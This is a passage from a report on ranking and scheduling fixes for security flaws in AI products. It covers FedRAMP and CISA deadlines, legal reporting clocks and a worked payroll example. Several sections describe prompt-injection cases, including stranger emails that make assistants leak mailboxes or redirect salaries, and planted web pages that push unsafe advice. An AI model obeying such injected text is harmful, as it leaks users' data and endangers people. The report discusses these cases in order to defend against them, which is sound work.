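FedRAMP, the US government programme that certifies cloud services for federal use, has a default rule for such doubts. Its *Vulnerability Evaluation and Reporting* (2026) requires providers to assume that an attacker can automate any exploit unless they have evidence to the contrary, so a provider that wants more time has to do the research to find that evidence.

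The rules become mandatory on 7 December 2026. FedRAMP had planned to introduce them in June 2027 but brought the date forward because of CISA's directive (FedRAMP, 2026). Until 7 March 2027, a provider that isn't ready can keep its certification under a corrective plan that its government customers will know about. After that, FedRAMP will revoke the certification of any provider that still isn't ready. An AI company that sells a certified cloud service to US agencies has to follow these rules even though CISA's directive doesn't bind it directly.

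Providers assess whether an attacker is likely to be able to exploit the flaw, whether something sent from the internet can trigger it, and how badly an attack would affect government customers, on a scale from N1 to N5. FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Detection and Response* (2026) sets time limits based on these assessments and the class of certification. The table gives the limit for Class B and then for Class D, which has the shortest limits.

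| Effect of an attack | Exploitable and reachable | Exploitable, not reachable | Not likely exploitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| N5: debilitating for several agencies | 4 days / 12 hours | 8 days / 1 day | 32 days / 8 days |
| N4: debilitating for one agency or disruptive for several | 8 days / 2 days | 32 days / 8 days | 64 days / 32 days |
| N3: disruptive for one agency | 32 days / 8 days | 64 days / 16 days | 192 days / 64 days |
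| N2: narrow effects | 96 days / 24 days | 160 days / 96 days | 192 days / 192 days |

Flaws rated N1, which have minimal effects, have no fixed deadline. If a provider doesn't expect to remove a flaw or reduce its risk to a negligible level within 192 days of evaluating it, the provider must record the flaw as accepted and explain why. CISA's "next upgrade" lacks this useful safeguard.

Unlike CISA's table, FedRAMP's accounts for how many customers a flaw would harm and how badly. It also requires less by the deadline, since a provider can meet it with a partial fix that lowers the flaw's impact rating, for instance from N5 to N3, and then work on the rest. The rule is stricter for flaws in KEV, which FedRAMP expects providers to remove by CISA's date even if existing defences already block them.

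FedRAMP's time limits can be longer than CISA's, although FedRAMP says CISA has confirmed that providers who follow these rules will meet or exceed the directive's expectations. CISA's table sets a three-day deadline for an exposed, automatable flaw that gives total control, even when the flaw isn't in KEV. FedRAMP gives a Class B provider four days at N5 and eight at N4, starting only after the provider has evaluated the flaw, for which it suggests up to a week. FedRAMP words most of these limits as "should" rather than "must", but it calls them maximums and tells providers to act much faster.

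The 12-hour limit for Class D matches what CERT-In, India's national cybersecurity agency, expects. GitLab's procedure allows five days for the first look at a report. A company that has to act within 12 hours needs someone on call who can switch off a feature without waiting for a meeting.

### What goes wrong without a CVE

CISA's table works for the vLLM flaw because the flaw has a CVE and is in ordinary code. Suppose instead a company builds an assistant that reads employees' email and can load images from the web. A tester finds that instructions in a stranger's email can make the assistant leak an employee's mailbox, much as in EchoLeak, and that the attack works 2% of the time. The flaw is in the company's own product and has no CVE.

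A triager who reads CISA's questions literally will go wrong on all four:

- Without a CVE the flaw can't be in KEV, so the answer is no.
- The assistant runs on the internal network and only employees can log in, so it doesn't count as publicly exposed. But anyone in the world can send it an email.
- An attack that fails 98 times in 100 doesn't sound like one that attackers can "reliably automate", though a script can simply keep trying.
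- The attacker reads one mailbox and doesn't control the server, so the impact is partial.

Three answers of no and one of partial put the flaw in the lowest tier, to wait for the next upgrade.

FedRAMP's questions work better for this finding. Its rules cover weaknesses of any kind, including those found through bug bounties and penetration tests, so the finding needs no CVE to get a deadline. "Reachable" also covers data that arrives indirectly, as a stranger's email reaches the assistant. FedRAMP's example is the similar case of SQL injection, in which text typed into a public website reaches a private database and runs there as a command.

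FedRAMP's guidance is risky for prompt injection because it stops counting a flaw as reachable once a provider filters out the data that triggers it. That can work for SQL injection, where the dangerous input has a known form. A filter for prompt injection has to recognise any wording that might sway the model, and EchoLeak got past Microsoft's filter. A team should keep counting the flaw as reachable unless it has blocked the route the data takes, for example by stopping the assistant from reading outside email.

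An over-privileged agent fits both schemes badly because there may be no attack to rate. Suppose an internal maintenance agent has permission to delete the customer database, which it never needs to do, and nobody has found a way to trick it. Under CISA's table, the permission would stay in place until the next upgrade, even though the agent could delete the database by misunderstanding an employee's request.

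### A translation for AI findings

The following adaptation is this report's own and has no official standing. It keeps CISA's table and deadlines but rewords the questions to fit findings without a CVE.

| CISA's question | Question for an AI finding | How to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Is the flaw in KEV? | Has anyone used this technique in a real attack on this product or a component it relies on? | Check logs, suppliers' notices and public reports. A failed attack counts, but a researcher's test doesn't. |
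| Is the system publicly exposed? | Can an untrusted person get text, images or files to the model by any route? | Include email, support tickets, web pages and shared documents. Customers count as untrusted. |
| Can an attacker automate it? | Can a script keep trying until the attack works? | Assume yes. Change it to no only if tests show that a limit or a human check stops the attempts. |
| Is control total? | Could the attacker get everything the agent can read, or make it take its most damaging action? | Judge by the agent's permissions, including its access to other systems. A low success rate doesn't make the answer partial. |

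The first question has to be narrow. Attackers use prompt injection against many products, so if an attack on any product counted, the answer would be yes for every prompt injection finding and the question would be useless.

One extra rule protects against accidents as well as attacks. If an agent can do something irreversible that it doesn't need to do, and nobody has to approve it, the team should remove the permission within 14 days. This often only requires a change of settings.

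For four findings without a CVE and with no known attacks, the results are:

| Finding | CISA's wording | Translation |
|---|---|---|
| A customer can make the order-lookup chatbot reveal anyone's order | 14 days | 3 days |
| A stranger's email can make the in-house assistant leak a mailbox | Next upgrade | 3 days |
| Planted text can mislead an assistant that summarises policies approved by the legal team | Next upgrade | Next upgrade |
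| The maintenance agent can delete the customer database | Next upgrade | 14 days, under the extra rule |

The chatbot moves up because the attacker can get every order the tool can read, which counts as total control under the translation. The policy assistant stays where it was because the legal team's review keeps outsiders' text away from it and prevents a script from making repeated attempts.

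The translation could easily put too many findings in the three-day tier, since many customer-facing agents read untrusted text and most attacks on them are easy to script. A finding's tier would then depend almost entirely on the question about control. A team should test the translation on last year's findings before adopting it, to see whether the three-day tier contains the ones it now wishes it had fixed first. If the tier is too large, the team could reserve "total" for agents that hold sensitive data or can move money.

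The work required by a three-day deadline also has to be achievable. An engineer can probably add the order tool's missing permission check in that time, because it is ordinary code. Nobody can make a language model immune to hostile email in three days. For the in-house assistant, FedRAMP's approach of lowering the impact by the deadline therefore makes more sense than CISA's demand for a fix. The company could stop the assistant from loading outside images, test that the leak has stopped, and set a new deadline for the remaining flaw.

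If the company finds that somebody has already used the attack, it should save the evidence before changing anything. For an agent, that means the prompts, the documents it retrieved, its tool calls and anything it stored in long-term memory. Some of this may exist only on the model supplier's servers, so the company should find out in advance how long the supplier keeps it.

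## How do legal duties change the order of work?

Legal duties change the order of work most after someone exploits a flaw. Before that, most laws require a company to keep its AI systems secure but let it decide when to make repairs. After a successful attack, the company may have only 24 hours to send its first report, and the engineers who would fix the flaw also have to supply the facts for the report.

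### Reporting, security and repair dates

A duty to report sets a deadline for telling a regulator, customers or investors what happened. A duty to keep a system secure applies all the time and usually calls for measures in proportion to the risk. Few laws require a flaw to be fixed by a set date.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers of software and connected devices sold in the EU to report some flaws and to fix flaws. According to the official text on EUR-Lex, a manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are using a flaw in its product. From 11 December 2027, it must also sell products "without known exploitable vulnerabilities" and fix flaws "without delay", in relation to the risk they pose. The Act doesn't define "without delay" as a specific number of days.

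Rules for government systems, such as CISA's BOD 26-04 and FedRAMP, more often set repair deadlines. A government can also intervene over a single flaw, as the US did with the export controls on Fable 5, but teams can't plan for that in their schedules.

A company still can't wait as long as it likes to fix a flaw. The law firm Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) summarises guidance on the CRA that the European Commission published in July 2026. Manufacturers must judge risks against the level of security that the Act requires. Their own risk tolerance, commercial strategy and costs don't count, so expense is a weak reason to accept a risk. If the available measures can't reduce a risk far enough, the manufacturer may have to change the product's design, functions or intended purpose. Nobody can fully patch prompt injection, for example, so a manufacturer may have to remove the tool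 that makes an injection dangerous, even if customers like the tool. The guidance isn't binding, but regulators will probably follow it.

### What starts each clock

The table covers the main reporting laws. The maximum EU fine is the fixed amount or the percentage of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

| Law | What starts the clock | Deadline | Maximum penalty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
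| EU Cyber Resilience Act | The manufacturer learns that attackers have exploited a flaw, or learns of a severe incident | 24 hours, then 72 hours, then a final report | €15 million or 2.5% | 11 September 2026 (security duties: 11 December 2027) |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The provider learns of a serious incident | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for major disruption of critical infrastructure | €15 million or 3% | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products |
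| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | The developer learns that its model was involved in a serious incident | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice | €15 million or 3% | August 2025 (enforcement: 2 August 2026) |
| GDPR (EU data protection) | The organisation responsible for personal data learns of a breach that may put people at risk | 72 hours | €10 million or 2% | May 2018 |
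| NIS2 (EU essential and important services) | The organisation learns of a significant incident | 24 hours, 72 hours, then one month | At least €10 million or 2% for essential services, €7 million or 1.4% for important ones | October 2024, through national laws |
| DORA (EU financial firms) | The firm classifies an incident as major | 4 hours, and no more than 24 hours after learning of it; two further reports | Set by each country | January 2025 |
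| US SEC disclosure rule | A listed company decides that an incident is material to investors | 4 business days | No fixed amount | December 2023 |
| California SB 53 | The developer of a frontier model discovers a critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | A frontier developer determines that a critical safety incident has occurred | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million | 1 January 2027 |

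Every deadline in the table starts with an incident or a known attack, so a tester who finds a flaw that nobody has exploited doesn't trigger any of them.

The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems won't affect a triager's schedule for another year. Article 15 requires these systems to withstand attacks such as data poisoning, and Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (Cuatrecasas) explains that amendments adopted in July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules from August 2026 to the dates in the table. Under the amended text (Council of the EU, 2026), a high-risk system that meets the CRA's security requirements, and formally declares that it does, also satisfies Article 15. A company subject to both laws can therefore prepare for the CRA first. When the same company provides the model and the high-risk system, serious-incident reports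 will usually go to the EU's AI Office instead of a national authority.

Duties for general-purpose models already apply, but only developers of the most capable models have to report serious incidents. The Commission's voluntary Code of Practice of July 2025 gives signatories 2 days to report major disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach such as stolen model weights, 10 days for a death and 15 days for other serious harm. Enforcement of the underlying legal duties began on 2 August 2026, according to Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026*. A business that builds a chatbot on another company's model doesn't have these duties.

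The two US state laws are narrower than their names suggest. SB 53 addresses catastrophic risks, which the California State Assembly's analysis of the bill describes as those involving more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Reportable incidents also include a loss of control over a frontier model that injures or kills someone, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). An ordinary data leak from a chatbot falls well short of these criteria.

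New York's law has a shorter deadline, but lawyers differ on when it starts. Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* counts 72 hours from identifying an incident, while Berman and Oberfield (2025), in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, count from determining that one has occurred. Days could pass between the two. Both accounts, and the penalties in the table, predate amendments that the governor signed in March 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that the state's financial regulator can now write detailed rules. Those rules could settle when the deadline starts.

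GDPR's 72-hour deadline for reporting breaches applies unless the European Commission's November 2025 proposal becomes law. The proposal would extend the deadline to 96 hours and limit it to high-risk breaches.

### When does a company "know"?

Under the CRA, a flaw counts as actively exploited only if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it without the system owner's permission. An outside researcher's demonstration doesn't meet that test. An attacker's failed attempt probably doesn't either, although CISA would count it as exploitation for KEV. If a prompt injection works 2% of the time, the logs may show hundreds of failures before the one success that starts the reporting period, so someone has to search the logs for it.

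According to the law firm Lewis Silkin, the reporting duty also applies to products sold before the Act takes full effect, and it covers flaws in third-party components if attackers can exploit them in the finished product. A vendor that builds vLLM into its product therefore can't leave the reporting to vLLM's developers. The duty continues after the vendor stops supporting the product.

The Commission considers a manufacturer aware once an initial assessment has given it a reasonable degree of certainty. An alert at 9 a.m. might raise only a suspicion, but if an analyst has matched it to stolen records by 3 p.m., the manufacturer is aware. The EU's reporting platform opened on 11 September without a field for the moment of awareness in reports of exploited flaws, as cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026) points out. A manufacturer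 will therefore need its own records if it later has to prove it reported on time. The triager should write down when the alert arrived, when the team confirmed the attack, and what evidence convinced the team.

Reporting duties under DORA and the SEC rule depend on a company judging how serious an incident is as well as discovering it, which tempts companies to postpone the judgement. Both rules limit this delay. DORA requires a bank to report a major incident within 24 hours of learning about it, unless the bank needed longer to classify it, and the SEC rule requires a listed company to assess materiality "without unreasonable delay".

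### One leak, several clocks

Suppose a software vendor sells a customer-service agent to an online wine merchant with customers in the EU and California. The agent reads their messages and looks up their records, which include driving licence numbers that some of them sent to prove their age.

On Monday the vendor's tester finds that instructions hidden in a message can make the agent return other people's records. The tester used dummy accounts, and nobody has seen an attack. No legal reporting deadline starts, so the security ranking determines when the fix is due. If an outside researcher had demonstrated the flaw with real records, GDPR's breach rules could already apply, because they cover unauthorised access whatever the motive.

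At 9 a.m. on Tuesday, an alert shows hundreds of lookups in one session. By 3 p.m., an analyst has confirmed that somebody took the records of 12,000 customers, 5,000 of them Californians. The vendor tells the merchant at 5 p.m., and at 8 p.m. it releases a setting that switches off lookups.

Whether the CRA applies depends on how the vendor delivers the agent. Orrick says that software customers can only reach remotely usually falls outside the Act. If the merchant runs the agent on its own servers, the Act applies. The Act can also cover a hosted service if a product that customers install, such as a phone app, needs it to work. The table assumes that the merchant installed the agent.

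| Report | Who sends it | When it is due | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRA early warning | Vendor | Wednesday, 3 p.m. | The product, a title, and the EU countries where the vendor knows it is available |
| CRA notification | Vendor | Friday, 3 p.m. | The general nature of the flaw and the exploit, what the vendor has done, and what users can do |
| CRA final report | Vendor | Two weeks after Tuesday, 8 p.m. | A full description, severity, impact, details of the remedy, and anything known about the attacker |
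| GDPR notice to the merchant | Vendor | Without undue delay (sent Tuesday, 5 p.m.) | Enough for the merchant to make its own report |
| GDPR report to the regulator | Merchant | Friday, 5 p.m. | What happened, roughly how many people and records, likely consequences, measures taken, and a contact |
| GDPR notice to customers | Merchant | Without undue delay, if the risk to them is high | The likely consequences and what customers can do, in plain language |
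| California breach notices | Merchant | 30 days for customers, then 15 more for the attorney general | What happened, when, and which types of information leaked |
| SEC filing | Either company, if listed in the US | 4 business days after it decides the incident is material | The nature, scope and timing, and the effect on the business |

California's breach notification law applies to this leak because driving licence numbers are among the data it protects. Names and order histories alone would not have triggered it. SB 53 doesn't apply, even though the agent is sold in California. The AI Act's incident rules don't apply either, since an ordinary customer-service agent isn't a high-risk system. If the vendor's customer had been a bank, DORA could have required a first report within hours.

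CRA reports can be filed without a CVE identifier, which *Frequently Asked Questions* from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, lists as optional at every stage. The severity rating becomes compulsory in the final report, so a triager may have to justify a hurried "medium" to a regulator two weeks later.

The number of people affected is the hardest fact for the merchant to establish by Friday. If the agent's tool logs record each lookup, an engineer can count those people in an hour. Without the logs, the merchant may have to assume that the attacker took every record the tool could reach. Missing logs are therefore worth recording as a separate finding before any attack, because they can force the merchant to report that all its customers were affected rather than 12,000 people.

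The CRA and GDPR reports due on Friday must both describe what the company has done so far, which gives the vendor a strong reason to have a mitigation working by then, although none of these reports sets a date for repairing the agent. The vendor must also tell affected users of the product about the flaw and any steps they can take. Other shops that run the same agent will want the new setting on Tuesday night.

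A mitigation also starts the two-week countdown to the final CRA report. If the permanent fix takes three weeks, the vendor must send that report before the fix is finished. The report should call the setting that switches off lookups a mitigation and not imply that the flaw is gone.

On Tuesday afternoon, one person therefore copies the logs, another switches off the lookup tool, and a third starts the early warning. A small vendor may have only one engineer to do all three. The CRA partly allows for this, since microenterprises and small enterprises can't be fined for missing the 24-hour deadline, though they still have to meet the later ones.

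Consumer claims may cost more than fines. California lets consumers claim roughly $100 to $800 each when certain businesses lose sensitive data through inadequate security. For 5,000 Californians, the total would be $0.5 million to $4 million, though probably less in practice because only those whose licence numbers or similar data leaked could claim.

### Three ways to use legal exposure in a ranking

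A team can add legal exposure to the score, let it set a minimum urgency, or use it to break ties.

Adding legal exposure to the score can produce bad results. Suppose one hosted assistant reveals customers' email addresses to anyone who keeps asking. Another gives advice on home heating, and a planted web page can make it tell households to switch off their carbon monoxide alarms. Nobody has exploited either flaw. The ratings out of 10 below are invented but plausible.

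| | Email addresses | Carbon monoxide alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | 4 | 9 |
| Exploitability | 8 | 6 |
| Legal exposure | 9 | 2 |
| Score with severity and exploitability at 50% each | 6.0 | 7.5 |
| Score with weights of 40%, 40% and 20% | 6.6 | 6.4 |

Giving legal exposure a weight of only 20% puts the leaked addresses ahead of advice that could kill a family.

The legal rating is also hard to justify. Maximum fines don't help rank flaws because they depend more on the company than on the flaw. A manufacturer with €1 billion in turnover faces the same €25 million limit under the CRA for a minor breach as for a disastrous one. When regulators set the actual fine, they consider the nature, gravity and duration of the breach. The team has already counted gravity under severity, so a legal rating partly counts it again. Duration is a good reason not to leave a serious finding in the backlog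 for a year, especially as the ticket proves that the company knew about the flaw.

A score also omits deadlines. A legal rating of 9 doesn't show that a report is due at 3 p.m. on Friday, and the report is still due then even if the flaw's severity rating is low.

A minimum urgency works better for duties with dates. The team ranks every finding on security grounds and gives each a deadline. If a law or contract sets an earlier date for some of the work, that work moves up, but a later legal date never delays it. In the example, neither flaw has a legal date yet, so the alarm advice stays first. If somebody steals the email addresses, the investigation and the report go to the front of the queue, while the repair moves up only as far as the new evidence of an attack justifies.

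Legal exposure suits the role of tie-breaker when a duty has no date, such as the general duty to keep personal data secure. If two findings have the same severity, exploitability and deadline, the team starts with the one that could expose more people's records. Because legal exposure only breaks ties, a minor leak can't move ahead of a flaw that could kill someone. But a company that used only this method could miss a 24-hour reporting deadline because it had rated the finding low.

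Legal duties with deadlines should set a minimum urgency for a finding, and other legal duties should only break ties between findings. A lawyer should work out in advance which laws cover each product and put the answer in the product's record, so that engineers don't have to interpret terms like "remote data processing solution" during triage.

### Does this favour what regulators can see?

Critics can fairly object that considering legal exposure pulls attention towards harms that must be reported. Stolen email addresses can trigger a 72-hour reporting deadline, while dangerous heating advice from a hosted chatbot may trigger none of the deadlines in the table, even after somebody follows it. This bias matters more because most of the incidents in the database that Piao and colleagues examined involved unsafe content rather than data leaks.

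A minimum urgency reduces the bias but doesn't remove it. It can't lower the formal priority of the alarm advice, but the same engineers do both jobs, so if three reports take up their week, work on the heating assistant is delayed.

Companies can best handle legal deadlines by keeping the legally required work small. The law requires a report, and often evidence and a notice to users, by a set deadline, but rarely the permanent fix. A company that moves the whole repair forward because a regulator is watching does so by choice. Lawyers and support staff can write much of the report while engineers establish the facts.

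A company can also face legal claims over a flaw that has no reporting deadline. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, covers software. A family poisoned by carbon monoxide could seek compensation from the company behind the assistant. A legal rating based only on regulators' deadlines would miss this, so 2 out of 10 was probably too low.

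A company can also set its own minimum urgency for flaws that could injure someone, so that they are never due later than a flaw that could leak an email address. To check whether the rule works, it can list the fixes that legal deadlines moved up in the past year and the more severe findings that were delayed as a result. If the delayed findings include anything like the alarm advice, the company needs more people for reporting or a stricter limit on what counts as legally required.

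No ranking method can resolve the second part of the objection, which is that teams with good monitoring will have more legal work than careless competitors. Most of these deadlines start when a company learns of an attack, so a company that doesn't look has fewer of them. Data protection regulators expect organisations to be able to detect breaches and to investigate promptly, but it is harder to prove that a company should have known about an attack than to prove that it did.

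### Contracts and publication dates

Contracts set repair dates more often than laws do. Companies that handle card payments agree to follow the industry's security standard, PCI DSS, which requires them to install patches for critical flaws within a month of release. A business customer may demand notice of a breach within 24 hours or fixes for critical flaws within 30 days. A vendor that misses a deadline may have to pay compensation or may lose the customer.

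Some contract terms pass legal duties down the supply chain. Under DORA, banks must include certain terms on service levels, security and help with incidents in their contracts with technology suppliers. An AI vendor that has never dealt with a financial regulator may therefore have to answer a bank's questions outside business hours.

Contract deadlines tied to CVSS scores need careful wording because official scores can differ, as they did for EchoLeak. A prompt injection in the vendor's own agent may have no published score. The contract should specify who scores findings and cover those without a CVE. It should also let the vendor meet the deadline with a mitigation, because a flaw in a model's behaviour may have no complete fix.

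Outside researchers also set deadlines. Many give a vendor 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it, a limit that Google's Project Zero team made common. Project Zero allows up to 14 more days if a patch is nearly ready. If the vendor meets the 90-day limit, the team waits a further 30 days to publish the details. For a flaw already under attack, it allows only 7 days. CERT/CC normally publishes after 45 days, whether or not a patch exists.

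These limits are tight for AI products. A 90-day limit on EchoLeak would have run out in April 2025, when Microsoft was still on its first attempt at a fix. If customers have to install the update themselves, the vendor also needs to release it several weeks before publication.

A publication date has no legal force, but missing it can be more dangerous than missing a regulator's deadline because publication helps attackers, as the Langflow advisory did. The team should aim to give customers a fix or mitigation by that date, or sooner if other factors make the flaw more urgent.

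A vendor may have only a partial fix for a flaw in a model's behaviour when the 90 days end. It can ask the researcher to publish the type of attack but withhold the exact prompt. Researchers are more likely to agree if the vendor has kept them informed and offers a specific new date. If the same attack works on several developers' models, one developer's announcement can expose the others, so they need to agree on a date through the researcher or a coordinator such as CERT/CC.

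The CRA's reporting period starts when the vendor learns of the first successful attack after a flaw is published, not when the flaw is published. Whoever files the reports should be on call the week of publication.

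## What gets fixed in 30 days, three months and six months?

Security teams need a plan as well as a deadline for each finding, because the same few engineers have to meet all the deadlines. Teams often divide the work into phases that end after 30 days, three months and six months. These periods began as deadlines for different levels of severity, but they are more useful for separating quick changes from slow ones.

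### Where the 30, 90 and 180 days come from

FedRAMP used this scheme for years. An early version in *Proposed Security Assessment & Authorization for U.S. Government Cloud Computing*, archived in August 2011, required cloud providers to mitigate high-level flaws within 30 days of discovery and moderate ones within 90. If a patch would harm the system, the provider could submit a workaround for approval. Low-level flaws had no deadline until FedRAMP set one of 180 days on 31 January 2018, according to the revision history in its *Continuous Monitoring Strategy Guide* (2018). Its *POA&M Template Completion Guide* (2018) records the same limit on the same date for low findings from automated tools.

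FedRAMP may have borrowed the numbers from elsewhere. The 30-day deadline fits the routine at the time, when providers scanned their systems every month and had 30 days to install a new security update.

The final version of the rule, in FedRAMP's *Plan of Action and Milestones (POA&M)*, allows 30 days to fix critical and high risks, 90 days for moderate risks and 180 days for low risks. FedRAMP has kept that page only for reference since 24 June 2026. FedRAMP (2026) called the monthly scanning process "insufficient" for CISA's new directive, and the replacement time limits also depend on exposure and impact.

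One of the old rules still suits AI products. It required a provider waiting for a supplier's patch to use other controls to bring a high risk down to moderate within 30 days, and to ask the supplier about progress every month. A company waiting for a model developer to retrain a model is in the same position.

Recent guidance on AI security also works in phases, but with different dates. The closest match is the Cloud Security Alliance's *The "AI Vulnerability Storm"* (2026), a plan for security chiefs facing many flaws found by AI. It allows 45 days for defending a company's own agents, 90 days for an inventory of its systems, six months for hardening them and a year for setting up a permanent team to find and repair flaws. The alliance admits that this timetable may be unrealistic for some organisations. It also advises that long-term goals be "a quarter away at most", although its own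 timetable runs to a year. *Implementing Frontier AI Security*, a roadmap from the security vendor Palo Alto Networks, spends the first 30 days on finding where AI operates, who owns it and how to contain it, then moves on to enforceable controls and finally to a standing programme. OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing* tells testers to draw up an action plan and retest the fixes, but gives no timescale for either.

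Unlike the old FedRAMP rule, the Cloud Security Alliance's table gives each job a start date as well as a finish date. For example, its new governance process should start this week and finish in six months. The start date is useful because teams easily forget to begin a six-month job until month four.

### Why the first month needs an inner step

Thirty days is too long for a flaw that attackers can already use. Attackers reached Sysdig's Langflow decoys within 20 hours, and CISA now gives federal agencies three days to fix the worst cases.

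A supplier's patch can also help attackers, because it shows what was wrong. In *Patch-to-PoC* (2026), AI agents tried to build demonstrations of 100 known flaws in the Linux kernel. They succeeded with 56 in the first run, 52 in a second, and 64 in total across repeated runs. A demonstration is less than a finished attack, but an attacker needs only one usable flaw, and the models have improved since February.

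The Cloud Security Alliance cautions that faster exploitation has not yet brought a proportional increase in damage, and that many of the worst recent incidents involved stolen credentials, deception or suppliers rather than new flaws. This is a good reason to treat a leaked password as urgently as an exploited server.

Even the old FedRAMP rules let the government make an exception in emergencies and order a provider to treat a critical flaw as an incident that needed immediate action. One example of such a flaw is Heartbleed, a 2014 bug that exposed the memory of web servers. A team should now make this a normal part of its schedule, with a first step taken within hours or days to stop the attack, even if the full repair takes longer.

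### What belongs in each phase

| Finish within | Work | Why then |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days | Exploited software that outsiders can reach, leaked credentials that still work, and agent permissions that outsiders can already abuse | Attackers need no more preparation, and a patch or a change of settings often stops them |
| 30 days | Other exposed software, the remaining excess permissions, and missing logs | One team can usually make the change by itself |
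| 3 months | Separation of customers' data, approval steps, retrieval access rules, and regression tests | Several teams share the code and data, so the change needs design and testing |
| 6 months | Redesign of how untrusted text reaches tools, model replacement or retraining, and supply-chain checks | The work affects many features or depends on suppliers |

In the first 30 days, the team should revoke any leaked credentials, then check whether anyone used them. Deleting a credential from the file where it appeared achieves little, because somebody may have copied it.

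Permission fixes come early in the schedule because an agent can log in correctly and still do things nobody intended. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) explains that a valid credential doesn't establish which actions the agent is authorised to take. Removing an unused permission also limits the damage from attacks nobody has discovered yet.

Logging also belongs here, although missing logs harm nobody directly. A permission check added later can still cover old data, but a team can't recover records of tool calls the system never kept.

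The **three-month** fixes include separating customers' data and adding approval steps. Separating the data may mean moving every document into a new store and changing each program that reads it. Approval steps take some design because the team has to decide which few actions justify interrupting somebody. The OWASP AI Exchange recommends testing whether urgent or confusing wording gets a bad request past the approver.

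Retrieval access rules apply the original documents' permissions to an assistant's search. The OWASP AI Exchange advises testing the search index without the model, using different users' credentials. The test fails if the index returns a forbidden document, even if the model would not use it. Testers should also withdraw someone's access to a document and confirm that it disappears from the index and any cached results.

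Regression tests repeat old attacks to check that the fixes still block them. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) proposes turning every production failure into a permanent test once it is fixed. Under its method, experts may retire an obsolete test after a review, but nobody may drop a failing test just to ship a release. Building up these tests takes time and relies on the logs from the first month.

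The slowest fix, due **by six months**, changes how untrusted text reaches an agent's tools. For example, one model could read incoming email and do nothing except fill in a form with fixed fields, such as the type of request and the month. Ordinary code would then decide which tool to call. An attacker could still get a false value into the form but could no longer write free-form instructions to the part that calls tools. This can take months because every feature that relied on the old design has to change.

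Replacing or retraining a model comes late because the team needs regression tests to tell whether the new model is safer. Supply-chain checks, such as confirming who published a model file and that nobody has altered it, often have to wait for suppliers' answers and contract renewals. A team that finds a malicious file should remove it the same day.

### Eight findings at a payroll company

Suppose a company called Pellworth sells payroll software to small businesses. Employees of those businesses can email an AI assistant about their pay, and the assistant also searches personnel documents the businesses upload. A round of testing produces eight findings.

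Pellworth can spare the equivalent of one full-time engineer, or 130 working days over six months. The three managers who own the findings share this time. The figures are invented. The third column combines exploitability and exposure into the chance of a loss within six months if nobody acts. The loss excludes fines.

| Finding | Severity | Chance | Loss | Legal exposure | Engineer-days | Owner |
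|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Model files:** servers load models from a public site without checks | 9.8 | 2% | €1,000,000 | No dated duty before an attack | 20 | Platform |
| **Mixed index:** one index holds every customer's documents, and only the prompt keeps them apart | 9.3 | 20% | €900,000 | The largest customer's contract requires a fix within 60 days | 30 | Search |
| **Injection:** a stranger's email can make the assistant change the account a salary goes to | 9.1 | 30% | €400,000 | Claims from unpaid employees | 45 | Assistant |
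| **Gateway:** a model gateway on the internet has a flaw listed in KEV | 8.8 | 60% | €500,000 | 72-hour report if personal data leaks | 2 | Platform |
| **Key:** a working storage key is in a public code repository | 8.1 | 50% | €200,000 | 72-hour report if personal data leaks | 1 | Platform |
| **Access rules:** employees can find confidential documents about colleagues | 6.5 | 40% | €100,000 | 72-hour report if someone reads them | 16 | Search |
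| **Permission:** the assistant can change bank details, which no feature requires | 5.7 | 20% | €100,000 | None by itself | 1 | Assistant |
| **Logs:** nobody records the assistant's tool calls | 2.0 | – | – | None by itself, but reports would lack facts | 3 | Platform |

The chance and loss for the permission cover only accidents, in which the assistant misunderstands an employee and changes the wrong account.

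**Ranking by severity.** Under FedRAMP's old rule, the first five findings would be due within 30 days. Fixing them would take 98 engineer-days, and Pellworth has about 21 in that time. If the engineer starts with the highest score, fixing the model files, the index and the injection would take 95 engineer-days. Pellworth wouldn't patch the gateway until week 20, although attackers are already exploiting that flaw elsewhere.

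Pellworth ranks fixes by risk reduced per engineer-day. It multiplies the chance of each loss by its size, then divides by the days the fix takes. The gateway has a 60% chance of a €500,000 loss, which is an expected loss of €300,000. Fixing it takes two days, so each day removes €150,000 of expected loss. The model files have a 2% chance of a €1 million loss, or €20,000. Fixing them takes 20 days, so each day removes €1,000. Pellworth uses money and probabilities because multiplying severity scores would give meaningless results.

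The calculation above treats the findings as separate, but some depend on others or share a cause. Adjusting for these links gives the final order.

| Finding | Place by severity | Risk reduced per engineer-day | Place by that measure | Final place | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | 4 | €150,000 | 1 | 1 | Week 1 |
| Key | 5 | €100,000 | 2 | 2 | Week 1 |
| Permission | 7 | €20,000 | 3 | 3 | Week 1 |
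| Logs | 8 | €0 | 8 | 4 | Week 2 |
| Mixed index | 2 | €6,000 | 4 | 5 | Week 8 |
| Access rules | 6 | €2,500 | 6 | 6 | Week 9 |
| Model files | 1 | €1,000 | 7 | 7 | Week 15 |
| Injection | 3 | €2,667 | 5 | 8 | Week 24 |

The logs move up from last place to fourth because without them Pellworth can't tell whether anyone has already used the injection and can't build realistic regression tests. The formula gives them no value because they don't prevent attacks.

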